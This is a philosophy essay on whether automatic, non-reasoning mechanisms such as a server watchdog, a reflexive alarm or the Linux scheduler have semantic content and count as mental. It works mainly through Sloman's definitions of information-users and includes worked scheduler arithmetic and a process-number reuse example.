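# Semantic content without rationality: whether automatic processes in machines count as mental

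## The question and the terms it uses

Beliefs, maps and newspaper reports are each about something, and each can be wrong about it. Philosophers call this feature semantic content. An old question is whether a thing must be able to reason, at least passably well, before any of its states can have such content. The question arises for computers, which contain many mechanisms that store records, read them and act on them without doing anything like weighing reasons. If those records have content, then content does not require reasoning. Whether anything in such a mechanism is also mental is a further question, though the two are easily confused.

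Suppose a shop's server runs a payment program that writes the current time to a file once a second. A second program, the monitor, reads the file every five seconds. If the latest time stamp is more than ten seconds old, the monitor changes an entry in its own table from "running" to "stopped" and starts a new copy of the payment program. One night, a disk fault prevents new time stamps from reaching the file. The payment program is still taking payments, but the monitor changes the entry to "stopped" and starts an unnecessary second copy.

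An engineer would say that the monitor made a mistake, because it recorded the payment program as stopped when the program was running. Yet nothing in the monitor considered whether the disk might be at fault or compared restarting with waiting. It subtracted one number from another and followed an instruction. Is the entry in the table really about the payment program, or is that only the engineer's way of talking? If it is about the program, does that make anything in the monitor mental?

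Both questions also arise about automatic processes in people. When a puff of air reaches the eye, the lid closes before the person has decided anything. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, gives blinking as an example of what control information produces when activated. *In the Blink of an Eye*, a psychological study of the startle reflex, describes automatic processing as the registration, analysis and identification of a stimulus, whether or not the person is attending to it. Identifying a stimulus means taking it for one thing rather than another, which already sounds like content. The blink is a complicated example because it happens in someone who can reason, and the monitor is complicated because people wrote it and chose the labels in its table.

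### Content and information

The semantic content of a state is what the state is about and how it presents that thing as being, so the state can be correct or incorrect. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, treats room for error as a constraint on any theory of representation. A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The example involves a state in the person's brain, the state's target (the paper), and its content (*cat*). The error is a mismatch between target and content. If the monitor's entry has content, it can be analyzed in the same way: the state is a pattern in memory, the target is the payment program, and the content is *stopped*.

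If aboutness did not require the possibility of error, far too many things would have it. The number of rings in a tree stump correlates with the number of years the tree lived, but a severe drought can leave the tree with fewer rings than years. Someone who counts the rings then gets the age wrong. The tree has made no error, partly because, as Martínez mentions, nothing in the tree reads the rings.

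The routine that restarts programs does read the monitor's entry. This helps, but it doesn't settle whether the entry was an error, because it may have recorded only that the latest time stamp in the file was more than ten seconds old, which was true all night. Bogdan makes a similar point about altimeters in *Information and Semantic Cognition*. An altimeter responds to air pressure, and its reading is about altitude only for people who know how pressure and altitude are related. On Bogdan's view, the altimeter lacks a goal that the information serves and some behaviour that depends on it. The monitor does rather better by that test, because it restarts the program, and there is no point in doing that unless the program has stopped.

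The word "information" causes much of the trouble here, because its best-known technical sense has nothing to do with content. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured information by the range of messages from which a source selects one. If there are *M* equally likely messages, each carries log₂ *M* bits, so a teletype with 32 symbols sends five bits per symbol. If the messages are not equally likely, a message of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so rarer messages carry more. If the monitor finds a fresh time stamp 999 times in 1,000, a fresh one carries about 0.0014 bits and a stale one about ten. These figures would be the same for a coin weighted to the same odds, and they don't depend on whether the entry "stopped" is correct.

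Shannon called the semantic aspects of communication "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, adds that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. So the number of bits a device handles is no evidence that any of its states is about anything.

Some philosophers use the word "information" in a much more demanding sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) sets out Luciano Floridi's theory, which counts data as semantic information only if they are both meaningful and true. On that usage, a false entry in a table carries no semantic information, but it still has semantic content.

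### Reasons, reflexes and machines

A belief or an action is rational when it meets the standards of good reasoning. An administrator who sees the entry "stopped", checks the bank's records, finds money still arriving and concludes that the monitor is wrong is being rational. It would be irrational for a second administrator to read the same records and, out of dislike for the colleague who wrote the program, keep insisting that it is down. The narrowing of a pupil in bright light is arational, meaning that the standards of good reasoning do not apply to it. *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (Davidson, 2004) uses the word "nonrational" for such cases and describes irrationality, by contrast, as "a failure within the house of reason".

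A belief can be incorrect without being irrational. Suppose the bank's records were out of date that night and showed no payments. The first administrator would have reasoned faultlessly to the false belief that the program was down. Content is judged by whether it fits the facts, and reasoning by whether it is done well. The dispute is over whether the first standard can apply to a thing when the second does not.

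An automatic process runs when its triggering conditions are met, without comparing options or weighing reasons. Psychologists often use the word to mean more than this. *Automaticity revisited*, which concerns whether print activates the meanings of words, uses the criteria that a process starts without intent and that other processes can neither stop it nor interfere with it. *Automaticity*, an article on addiction, follows the psychologist Agnes Moors in treating automaticity as a set of separate features, so that a process can be automatic in some ways and not in others. The monitor would meet some of these criteria but not all, since it starts without intent but another program can shut it down.

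"Automatic" describes how a process runs, whereas "arational" concerns which standards apply to it, and inferring one from the other requires an argument. A snap judgement that a stranger is dishonest, for example, may be automatic by nearly every criterion and still deserve criticism as irrational.

To tell whether a process is automatic, we have to look at the architecture of the information-processing system, which consists of its parts, their functions and how they affect one another. The monitor has a timer, a routine that reads the file, a table and a routine that restarts programs. Outward behaviour is a poor guide to architecture. Another program might respond to a stale time stamp by listing several possible responses, estimating the disadvantages of each and then picking the restart. It would have done the same thing as the monitor on the night of the jammed disk, but its choice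 would not have been automatic.

These parts belong to a virtual machine, which is a machine made of software states and processes rather than chips and wires. It runs on physical hardware but can be described in its own terms. (Cloud computing companies use the phrase more narrowly, for a simulated computer.) Sloman's examples include chess programs, word processors and operating systems. He points out that the parts of a virtual machine need not match the parts of the hardware in any simple way. The computer may move the monitor's table to different memory cells while the monitor is running, but the entry for the payment program remains the same entry. Physics also cannot define the terms people use to describe virtual machines. Sloman's example is "checkmate", and another is "stopped", as the monitor's table uses it. When people ask whether a state of a computer is about anything, they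 usually mean a state of a virtual machine.

### The argument in six steps

With these terms in place, the case for counting some automatic processes in machines as mental goes as follows.

1. Some mechanisms acquire, store and use information.
2. Their states therefore have semantic content.
3. These mechanisms are neither rational nor irrational.
4. So content does not require rationality.
5. States with content of this kind, in this role, are mental.
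6. So some arational processes in machines are mental.

"Machines" in step 6 means artefacts. Sloman also counts living organisms as machines, but on that usage an ordinary blink might be enough to make step 6 true.

Whether the "therefore" in step 2 is justified depends on what "information" means in step 1. *KernTune* describes a prototype Linux tool that monitors certain measures of performance, uses them to classify the system it is running on, and adjusts the settings to suit. The tool clearly acquires, stores and uses information in Shannon's sense, but nothing about content follows from that. If "information" in step 1 already means information *about* the system, then step 2 follows, but step 1 needs defending. Either way, somebody has to show that the tool's classification is about the system in a way that does not depend on an engineer's reading of it.

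Step 4 contradicts the rationality requirement, the thesis that only something largely rational can have states with semantic content. One good counterexample would refute the thesis, but the blink and the monitor are both open to dispute. A defender can reply that the states behind a blink have content only because they belong to a rational person, and that the monitor's entry has content only because rational people wrote the program and read its table. A bacterium would be a better case because it has neither a rational owner nor a designer. Bogdan says that the philosopher Fred Dretske convinced him that bacteria have semantic information. If Dretske is right, step 4 may be true even if every state of every computer gets its content from people. But if computers do get their content that way, step 6 is doubtful, because content that comes from an engineer seems a poor basis for calling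 anything mental.

Step 4 could also be true and step 6 false simply because step 5 is false. A printed railway timetable has content, can be wrong and does no reasoning, but nobody thinks anything about it is mental. The defender of step 5 will answer that a timetable just hangs on the wall, while the monitor uses its entry to control what happens next. That is a fair answer, and it is why step 5 includes the words "in this role".

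But Bogdan's main example, an automatic door opener, also uses its information. He starts with a photocell and builds it up in stages until it handles semantic information. He still doesn't call that information mental. If having a mind were only a matter of semantic facts, he argues, a door opener or a crab would have one. He treats mental information as a third kind, distinct from the material and the semantic, that is used in believing, planning and inferring. Someone who agrees with Bogdan can accept steps 1 to 4 and reject step 6 without contradiction, so step 5 needs its own argument. Step 5 could still be true, since Bogdan mostly asserts the difference between semantic and mental information here and leaves the argument for it to other writings.

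Conversely, if some sensations are not about anything, a process could be mental without having any content, so step 6 might be true even if step 4 were false.

Hardly anyone denies step 1 if "information" is used in a thin enough sense. Davidson denies step 2 for any mechanism that lacks a web of beliefs and reasons. According to Martínez, Michael Rescorla wants proof that a content explains something before accepting it. Daniel Dennett has better grounds for denying step 3, because he thinks that finding content in a mechanism already involves treating it as rational.

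Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, challenges step 3 from the opposite side by describing mental modules (self-contained mechanisms within a mind) that are highly *irrational*. But a thoroughly irrational mechanism with content would refute the rationality requirement as surely as an arational one. Few people reject step 4 without also rejecting step 2 or step 3, apart from those who say that the content derives from a rational owner or designer.

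Bogdan denies step 5, and with it the inference to step 6. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's view supports step 5, since he held that direction toward an object distinguishes mental phenomena from everything else. Sloman accepts that computers have content and holds that most reactive mechanisms, which respond directly to conditions, are neither rational nor irrational. He also thinks that many words for mental states refer to loose clusters of abilities with no agreed boundary. If "mental" is such a word, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether step 5 holds for something as simple as the monitor.

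## Sloman's case for content in mechanisms that only react

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who became a professor of artificial intelligence, spent some twenty years trying to explain how a mechanism could have states that are about things without having reasons for anything. In 1985 he argued that ordinary computers attach simple meanings to some of their symbols. In 1994 he described minds as control systems, and in 2002 he concluded that minds need not be rational. In 2005, with Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz, he tied the use of information to the needs of whatever uses it. The 2005 account is the strongest, mainly because it can repair a fault in the 1985 argument.

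### Symbols that a computer uses

In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), Sloman starts by comparing a computer with a filing cabinet, which contains information but understands none of it. A computer does more with its contents than a cabinet does, but so does a photocopier, so Sloman asks what else a machine would need in order to understand.

The main obstacle is what Sloman calls the semantic linkage problem. Someone who uses a symbol to refer to an object seems to need some other access to that object. Translating the symbol into another notation inside the machine doesn't solve the problem, because something must then link that notation to the object. He doubts, for instance, that the story-understanding programs of the time could really think about parties or passionate murders, although they printed sentences about them.

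He begins his answer with objects inside the machine, where the link can be a fairly simple causal one. A memory address makes the computer read from one location and not from another. For a symbol S and a user U, which can be a plain computer with no AI program, he offers roughly these definitions:

- S refers to an object for U if S makes U's activities involve that object.
- S denotes an action to U if S makes U do it.
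- S means to U that something is the case if, in some contexts, S causes U to act in certain ways only when it is the case.

U need not have purposes to "use" something. Sloman points out that a plant uses water in photosynthesis without having any. The definitions refer to causes and conditions and do not require reasoning.

The shop's monitor raises a problem for these definitions. Its test causes a restart only when the latest time stamp is more than ten seconds old, so by the third definition the test means that the stamp is old. It can't mean that the payment program has stopped, because on the night of the disk fault the monitor restarted a program that was still running. Taken strictly, the definition allows an expression to mean only what is true every time the machine acts on it, so the machine could never act on a false expression. This is a serious problem if content requires the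 possibility of error.

Sloman raises a related difficulty himself. Computers mark truth values with 1 and 0, but what makes 1 stand for "true"? A circuit that gives 1 when both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, computes "and" if 1 means "true". If 1 means "false", the same circuit computes "or", because it gives "false" only when both inputs are false.

Sloman suggests a few things that could distinguish true from false in a machine. The machine might check its stored statements and reject some, so that the true ones are those that can survive thorough checking. Or it might by convention store true statements without a label. He finds a deeper difference in how beliefs relate to motives, where truth is the value of beliefs that generally allow desires to be satisfied "by rational planning".

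This last suggestion is a problem for anyone who thinks a mechanism can have content without rationality. If it takes rational planning to make 1 mean "true", a mechanism that can't plan has no true or false states. Checking doesn't help the monitor either, because the monitor never reviews its own entries. Sloman calls such checking an elementary form of self-consciousness, which a mechanism that only reacts probably lacks.

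A machine needs more than an address to refer to an object outside itself. Sloman thinks that reference to a particular physical thing, such as the Tower of London, requires some causal link to it, though the link can be very indirect. He argues that a program with only a screen and keyboard could still think about the same world as one connected to cameras and mechanical arms, much as a blind and paralysed person can who is able to talk and listen. If a machine uses its internal structures to guide actions and predict the results, only some environments would fit those structures. This narrows down what they could be about, but never to one possibility. Sloman accepts that meanings stay partly indeterminate, for people as well as for machines.

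### Control by information

The safety valve on a pressure cooker opens when the pressure gets too high. The steam lifts the weight that keeps the valve closed, so the pressure that the valve responds to also supplies the energy to open it. An electronic valve could have the same effect using a gauge that stores a number, a program that compares the number with a limit, and a motor that opens the valve if the number is too high. The stored number determines whether the valve opens, but the energy to open it comes from somewhere else.

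Sloman's 1994 paper, *Semantics in an Intelligent Control System*, uses this kind of selection to distinguish control by information from control by physical law alone. The simplest form of selection is the conditional "if condition then action 1 else action 2". The electronic valve obeys the laws of physics just as the steam does, but the same voltages in the same memory cell could open a valve, send an email or do nothing, depending on how the program uses them.

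The conditional form fits nearly everything, so it is not enough by itself. "If the pressure is high, lift; otherwise stay down" describes the old valve, and a similar sentence would describe a boulder. The electronic valve also has a separate state that other parts can read, and that somebody could connect to a different action without changing the gauge.

Control by information can also come in layers, where one state changes how the machine tests another. Suppose the monitor keeps its limit of ten seconds in a file, and a backup program raises the limit to sixty every night because backups slow the disk down. The new limit changes which time stamps the monitor will count as too old at its next check, but doesn't itself restart anything. A third program might switch this adjustment off at weekends, and the effect of its setting on what the machine does would be even less fixed. Sloman sees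 a mind as a control system with many levels of this kind that can also modify itself.

In 2002 Sloman answered the objection that only the hardware, and not the program's states, causes anything to happen. He said this treats causation as a sort of fluid, so that if the physical events have all of it, none is left for the program's states. Poverty can cause theft, he says, although neither is a physical state. He prefers to understand causes through conditional statements. For example, if the limit had been a full day, the monitor would not have restarted the payment program that night. This is true whichever memory cells held the number. It's a good reason to think that the state makes a difference, but it doesn't show that what the state is *about* makes a difference.

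### Needs, functions and information-users

So far the selecting need not be for anything. A program that switched a light on and off according to the last digit of the time would be controlled by information, and nobody would care whether it got anything right. In *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes* (2005), Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz supply what is missing through a series of definitions. In substance they are these:

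1. A system has a *need* for whatever it requires in order to survive or to keep working. It doesn't have to want the thing or know about it.
2. A part O has the *function* of serving a need N of a system X in a context C if, in C, X has N and the presence of O tends to bring about what satisfies N.
3. A *need sensor* is a part whose function is to change state when the system has a certain need.
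4. A *fact sensor* is a part whose function is to change state with some other condition, one that bears on how the system can meet its needs.
5. A *direct control state* leads straight from sensing to action. A *mediated control state* works through further states, which record a need or a fact and which other parts can draw on.
6. An *information-user* is a system that has needs and uses states like these to meet them.

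Their apple example shows why the difference between direct and mediated control matters. Imagine an animal that grabs and eats whatever looks like an apple whenever its blood sugar is low. If seeing the apple only triggers eating, the resulting state could mean "eat that" as easily as "there is an apple". Sloman said in the 1985 paper that imperative meaning is basic in computers, and this animal's state has little more than imperative meaning.

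Now suppose the animal has a state that lasts for a few seconds after it sees an apple, and two other mechanisms use that state. One makes the animal eat the apple when its blood sugar is low, and the other makes it throw the apple at a predator that comes close. The apple state no longer works as a command, since what happens next depends on which need is active. If the animal is well fed and safe, nothing happens. This gives us some reason to think of the state as recording a fact, because that is how it contributes to two quite different actions.

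The animal still doesn't deliberate. If it is hungry and a predator appears, it can throw because of a fixed priority, without picturing both outcomes and comparing them.

The definitions also allow for error, which the 1985 ones did not. A part can have a function and fail to perform it, because the definition of function requires only that the part *tends* to bring something about. If a wax apple sets off the apple state and the hungry animal bites into it, the state has led to an action that doesn't feed the animal. The animal's need for food makes this a failure, with no reference to rational planning. Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz add that a system with intermediate states can derive some of them from others without sensing anything, and that such derivations can also go wrong, with some perhaps even producing desires that serve no need and kill whoever acts on them.

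These functions depend on what a part tends to do now, whereas the philosopher Ruth Millikan ties functions to a history of selection. In the 2002 paper Sloman had already rejected the idea that every mental mechanism must exist because of its benefits, since any complicated design has side effects, some of them harmful.

### Three layers and an alarm

An animal that can only react has at best a limited range of mental states, and Sloman wanted a way to specify which ones. In 2002 he divided the architecture of an adult human mind into three layers. The reactive layer evolved first. Its mechanisms run in parallel, and their automatic responses may move the body or only change another internal state. The deliberative layer does "what if" reasoning, in which it represents possible futures and forms plans. The newest layer, which he calls meta-management, monitors and evaluates processes in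 the other two and can partly redirect them.

All three layers work at the same time, and the higher ones aren't always in control. In grief, for example, the meta-management layer partly loses control of attention. Some animals may have only one or two of the layers, and Sloman tentatively suggests that insects have only the reactive one. An insect would then have a kind of awareness that can trigger suitable reactions, but no awareness of what might happen tomorrow.

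Sloman also says that the deliberative and meta-management layers are ultimately built out of reactive mechanisms. If he is right, parts that can't reason produce reasoning when a designer or evolution combines them in the right way. A theory that starts from rational agents will then have to explain at some point how they come to be made of parts that aren't rational. It doesn't follow that the parts have content of their own, since a word can have a meaning even though its letters don't.

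In addition to the layers, Sloman describes an alarm system, which he treats as an extension of the reactive layer. It receives signals from every main part of the architecture and can send control signals to all of them. It has to deal with sudden dangers and brief opportunities, which leave no time for elaborate inference, so it works by matching patterns. He says it will therefore probably make mistakes at times, though training may improve it.

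Suppose a walker jumps back from a curved stick because the alarm mechanism has treated it as a snake. The alarm is wrong, but nobody would accuse it of ignoring evidence or jumping to a conclusion, since it draws no conclusions. This looks like what the argument for content without rationality needs, which is an incorrect state in a mechanism that does not reason.

However, the alarm may have done what a good alarm should. If a bite is 1,000 times as bad for the walker as a needless jump, jumping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a snake is above one in a thousand. If one in a hundred such shapes is a snake, an alarm that responds to all of them will cause a needless jump 99 times out of 100, but it will still be far better than one that waits until a snake is confirmed. Sloman's description of the mechanism doesn't settle whether the alarm represented the stick as a snake, as a possible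 snake, or only as something worth jumping away from. If the content was "possible snake", the alarm made no mistake.

### Why the design and not the behaviour

The numbers in this example help explain the 1994 paper's claim that we should look for rationality in the design of such a system, not in its behaviour. It makes little sense to ask whether the walker's alarm had good grounds for each jump, but there are good grounds for having an alarm that goes off so easily. An engineer might have worked these out, but evolution involves no reasoning, so for a living walker "rational design" can only mean a design that someone could have had good reasons to choose.

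Eight years later Sloman stated the conclusion more broadly, writing that there is "no requirement of rationality" on minds and that most reactive mechanisms are neither rational nor irrational, because "they simply react". He presents this as a corollary, but the examples just before it are software bugs, addictions, harmful tastes and false generalisations that an animal picks up while learning. These are good evidence for the slightly different claim that minds can work badly, which hardly any defender of the rationality requirement would deny. Davidson, for one, allows for failures within a largely rational mind. Whether reactive mechanisms fall outside rational assessment altogether depends on how they work, and Sloman says little about that except that they simply react.

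Sloman has another reason to care how a mechanism works. Dennett recommends the intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Sloman prefers the design stance, which explains a system by what its parts do and what they are for. In 1985 he supported this preference by imagining a programmer who guesses every question the examiners will ask and stores the answers in a huge table. The program would pass the test but fail as soon as someone asked a question the programmer hadn't expected. No finite set of tests can rule this out, so it is risky to attribute understanding on the basis of behaviour alone.

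Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, describes a case closer to reactive mechanisms. One animal escapes from a threat through an automatic reaction fixed by its genes. Another makes the same movements because it understands what the threat implies and decides to get away. An observer might say that both were afraid, even though very different things happened inside them. Sloman thinks that observing behaviour cannot determine the architecture, because infinitely many architectures could produce the same behaviour over a whole lifetime.

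This is a good argument for looking inside, but it also makes the design stance difficult to apply to animals. Sloman compares working out the architecture of a machine we did not design to reconstructing the source code of a large old program. We often have the design documents for software, which is one reason computers make useful test cases, but the names in those documents prove nothing. Sloman agrees with an old complaint by the AI researcher Drew McDermott about people who say a program has goals and plans because it contains variables called "goal" and "plan". The same warning applies to an entry called "stopped".

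Sloman had already taken this approach in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978), and in a note last updated in 2019 he contrasts it with the methods of Dennett and the AI pioneer Allen Newell. He writes that both of them presumed rationality, whereas a designer considers functionality, which insects and microbes show is possible without rationality. A kidney also has functions without rationality, but its states are not obviously about anything. To get from functions to content, we need parts whose function is to vary with some condition so that other parts can respond to it. This is why the sensors in the 2005 definitions matter so much to the case for content.

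### What simple mechanisms lack

Sloman makes only a modest claim for these mechanisms. In the 2005 chapter, an information-user can have states that serve some of the functions of beliefs and desires without having explicit beliefs, desires or intentions. The apple-throwing animal has a state that guides it as a belief about an apple might, but it can't consider whether the belief is true, or want an apple when none is there and plan how to find one.

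The 1985 paper sets a stricter standard for full understanding. Sloman says that a machine cannot assign meanings as people do if its architecture doesn't distinguish beliefs from desires, plans and suppositions, partly because what people understand matters to them. For information to matter to a machine, the machine would need its own preferences and mechanisms that create or change its goals. Without these, it might understand well enough to be "an utterly slavish servant", but he would not want it to run a large company or look after children. An operating system that tunes its own settings is still far from having such goals.

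Sloman sees no sharp line between machines that understand and machines that don't, and he says that a simple computer attaches meanings "of a primitive sort" to its symbols.

### Whether the account assumes what it explains

A critic may suspect that this account is circular. Sloman explains content by the use of information, and if by "information" he already means information *about* something, he has assumed what he set out to explain.

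Sloman anticipated this complaint in 1985. He admitted that his discussion would "appear to be question-begging", since he presents fragments of evidence as if he had already made his case, and he replied that the number of fragments makes the case. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that computers resemble people in many ways. It won't persuade someone who thinks that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who use it, because that person can give the same answer to every fragment.

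Another reply is that "information" needs no definition. Ian Wright (2009), a former student of Sloman's, recalls in a mailing-list post learning from him that explicit definitions of the word are not very informative, because it gets its meaning from its role in explanatory theories, as "energy" does. This reply has some merit, but physicists can measure energy and agree on the result without a neat definition. Nobody has a comparable procedure for settling questions about content, such as whether the monitor's entry is about the payment program or only about the time stamp.

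The 2005 definitions offer a better defence, because information comes last in them. We can test this by retelling the apple story without words like "information", "sensor" or "record". An animal enters a certain state mostly when light from an apple reaches its eyes. If its blood sugar is low while it is in this state, its arm brings the object to its mouth, which usually feeds it. If it is also in a second state, which arises mostly when predators are near, its arm throws the object, which usually drives the predator off. Animals that never enter the apple state tend to die sooner.

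This version contains everything the definitions require without mentioning content, so the account is not circular. In *Consequences of a functional account of information*, Mann similarly puts function first, defining the mathematical measure of information relative to the function of its user. If function can come first even for a mathematical measure, Sloman's order of explanation seems less contrived.

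Avoiding the circle still leaves the question of *which* content the state has. The wax apple is useless as food, but it may be just as good as a real apple for throwing at a predator, so the apple state can fail the animal's need for food and still serve its need for safety. A natural way to state its content is "there is an apple", in which case the state is false, though a false belief can still lead to a successful action. But "there is something to eat or throw" would fit the animal's needs about as well, and on that reading the wax apple causes no error. Sloman can accept some looseness, since he has said all along that meanings are partly indeterminate. His definitions rule out many contents, such as one about the weather, but they may not rule out enough to determine when the animal is wrong.

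The account is also less secure for machines than for animals, because it requires the information to serve a need of the system that uses it. An animal that doesn't eat dies, so the need for food is clearly its own. The shop's monitor needs electricity and some memory, but checking time stamps gets it neither. The checking serves the shop's need to take payments. If the shop is the system with the need, then it is also the information-user, and it includes staff who can reason. If the system is the monitor alone, it has no need that the entry "stopped" helps to meet. A better candidate would be a program that manages something it cannot run without, as an operating system manages memory.

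## How an operating system keeps track of its processes

An operating system divides a computer's processor, memory and devices among the programs that run on it. It also depends on that processor and memory, so it may stop working if its records of them are wrong. This makes it a better candidate than the shop's monitor for an information-user in Sloman's sense. Linux is a convenient example because anyone can read its code.

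### Processes and their records

A program is a set of instructions, and a process is the activity of carrying them out. University of Auckland's *Doing the Work*, a teaching text, distinguishes a process from the program, from its results and from the computer in action. If two people on a server open the same text editor, there is one program on the disk but there are two processes, each with its own document and its own place in the instructions. (This sense of "process" is narrower than the one in "automatic process", which also covers blinks.)

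A server may have hundreds of processes but only a few processor cores, and each core can run only one process at a time. The system therefore runs a process for a few milliseconds, interrupts it, runs another, and comes back to the first one later. To do this, the kernel, which is the central part of the operating system, keeps a record of every process. The payment program's record might include these entries:

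| Entry | Example | What the kernel uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying number | 4711 | Finding the right record when another program sends the process a signal |
| State | Waiting for the disk | Leaving the process out of the queue until the disk responds |
| Priority | Weight 1024 | Setting the process's share of the processor |
| Memory | A list of areas | Keeping other processes out of those areas |
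| Time used | 6 milliseconds | Choosing which process runs next |

The kernel changes these entries all the time. When the disk responds to a process's request, for example, the kernel marks the process "ready to run" and puts it back in the queue.

### How the scheduler chooses

The scheduler is the part of the kernel that chooses the next process. Since version 6.6, Linux has been moving to a method called "Earliest Eligible Virtual Deadline First", or EEVDF. The Linux kernel documentation's *CFS Scheduler* describes the method EEVDF replaces, which is the easiest place to start.

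The older method imitates an imaginary processor that could run every process at once, with each getting an equal fraction of its speed. A real core has to take turns, so the scheduler keeps a running total of the time it has charged to each process, and it always runs the process with the lowest total. The technical name for this total is "virtual runtime". System Knowledge, an unofficial guide to Linux, gives the rule for calculating the charge:

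charged time = run time × 1024 / weight

The kernel counts each millisecond as less running time for a process with a higher weight, so that process gets to run for longer. Poli (2019), in *Question about sched_prio_to_weight values*, quotes the weights from the kernel's code. The default is 1024, and a process five priority steps lower has a weight of 335. Each step divides the weight by about 1.25. Five exact steps would give 336, and Poli concluded that the programmers had apparently adjusted the weights slightly to reduce rounding errors when the kernel divides by them.

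Suppose two processes start together on one core, and each has run for 6 milliseconds. The first has weight 1024, so its weighted runtime is 6 × 1024 / 1024 = 6 milliseconds. The second has weight 335, so its weighted runtime is 6 × 1024 / 335, or about 18.3 milliseconds. The first runs next because its weighted runtime is lower. If no other process needs the core, the first's weighted runtime will match the second's after about another 12.3 milliseconds. The first will then have run for about 18.3 milliseconds and the second for 6, in proportion to their weights.

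EEVDF still uses charged time, but it chooses in two steps. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *EEVDF Scheduler*, it first works out each process's "lag", which is positive if the process has had less than its fair share and negative if it has had more. Peter Zijlstra, who proposed the Linux version of EEVDF, gives the formula in a 2023 exchange on the kernel's mailing list:

lag = *w* × (*V* − *v*)

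Here *w* is the weight of the process, *v* is its charged time, and *V* is a reference value that is the same for all the processes. The lags must add up to zero, so *V* is the weighted average of the charged times:

*V* = (1024 × 6 + 335 × 18.34) / (1024 + 335) ≈ 9.04

The first process is below this average and the second is above it. Only processes with a lag of zero or more are eligible to run, so the first runs next under EEVDF too. We can check this without the formula. The two processes have run for 12 milliseconds in total, and the first one's weight entitles it to about 9.04 of those. It has had only 6, so its lag is about 3 milliseconds.

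If several processes are eligible, the scheduler picks the one with the earliest "virtual deadline", which is roughly what its charged time will be at the end of its next turn. Suppose a music player and a video converter both have the default weight and a charged time of 6 milliseconds. If the player requests turns of 1 millisecond and the converter requests turns of 3, their deadlines are 7 and 9, so the player goes first. A process cannot erase a negative lag by sleeping briefly, because the kernel reduces the lag only gradually.

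The Linux kernel documentation's *Scheduler* index still listed EEVDF in August 2026. That month, WinFuture's *Linux 7.3* (2026) reported that the coming version would include far-reaching scheduler changes to make games run more smoothly on older computers.

The scheduler is a reactive mechanism in Sloman's sense, not a deliberative one, though it is more elaborate than the monitor. It picks a process by comparing numbers, much as a bakery serves whoever holds the lowest ticket. A virtual deadline concerns the future, but the scheduler doesn't represent what would happen if it ran the converter first, or whether the user would mind a gap in the music.

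### What the charged time is about

A process's charged time can differ from how long it has run. The older scheduler started a new process's total near the lowest total then in the queue, so on a server that had been busy for a month, a process that had never run could have a charged time of many hours. If its total had started at zero, the new process would have had the core almost to itself until it caught up with processes that had been running for weeks.

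It is better to read the entry as a comparison of how far the process is ahead of or behind the others. This fits how the scheduler uses the number, since it never acts on one total alone. If the entry meant "this process has run for so many hours", it would be false from the start, even with the scheduler working perfectly. The kernel also keeps the actual run time in a separate entry. The name "virtual runtime" could easily have misled us here, as McDermott warned about variables called "goal".

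Even on the comparative interpretation, the entry can be wrong. Many servers are simulated computers that run on a larger one. Suppose the larger computer pauses the simulated one for 4 milliseconds while the first process is running. Unless the kernel corrects for the pause, it will record that the process ran for 10 milliseconds when it ran for only 6. The process will then seem to have used more of its share of processor time than it has, so it will wait too long for its next turn.

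### A number that outlives its process

The process number can lead to a more puzzling error. Suppose the payment program writes its process number, 4711, to a file when it starts. The shop has changed the monitor so that, when the time stamps are too old, it reads this file and sends a stop signal to process 4711 before starting a new copy. The stop signal is a precaution in case the old copy has frozen.

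One evening, an engineer switches the monitor off for an hour, and the payment program crashes in that time. The kernel can now reuse the number 4711. It assigns numbers in order and returns to the low ones after reaching the top of the range, which may not take long on a busy server. By the time the engineer switches the monitor back on, 4711 belongs to the nightly backup. The monitor finds an old time stamp, reads the file and sends the stop signal, which ends the backup.

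We could say that the number in the file was about the payment process, because that process put it there and the monitor was programmed to use it to stop that process. In that case, the number was still about the payment process after the crash, and the monitor stopped the wrong process.

But Sloman's 1985 definition gives the opposite answer. Under this definition, a symbol refers to an object for its user if it makes the user's activities involve that object. Using the number made the monitor's activity involve the backup, so the number referred to the backup, and the monitor stopped the process that its symbol referred to. This is another case where the 1985 definitions make error impossible.

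We might say that the kernel and the monitor use the number differently. The kernel uses 4711 to find whichever process has that number now, much as a hotel uses "room 12" for whoever is staying there tonight, so it delivered the signal to the correct process. The monitor uses 4711 as if it were a name for one particular process, and that name was out of date. I find this the most natural reading of the case, but it depends on what the monitor's use of the number is for, and a theory of content would have to say what determines that.

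Programmers treat this as a mistake. Linux now lets a program hold a reference that stays tied to the original process, so a signal sent after that process has ended fails. A monitor that used one would have left the backup alone. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux 7.3 lands with storage, scheduler, and perf fixes* (2026) describes a similar fault in the code that handles storage over a network, where an old tag could refer to a task that the system had already released. The fix added checks on the tags.

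Another fault in the same report is closer to what Sloman's 2005 definitions require, because the false record can harm the system that holds it. When Linux removed a tape drive, it could free the memory that held the drive's record before deleting the drive from its list. If a program tried to open the drive between those two steps, the list directed the kernel to memory that might already contain something else. Faults of this kind can crash the whole system, whereas the monitor can keep running after it loses track of the payment program.

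### McCarthy's case for machine beliefs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, went beyond talk of content to argue that some machines have beliefs. He sets out two tests in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). Ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it. Both tests appear in a draft from December 1976, in whose abstract McCarthy calls such ascriptions "correct and useful" if done conservatively. In the 1979 abstract, he calls them only "sometimes correct", but adds that they are sometimes necessary to express what we know about a machine's state.

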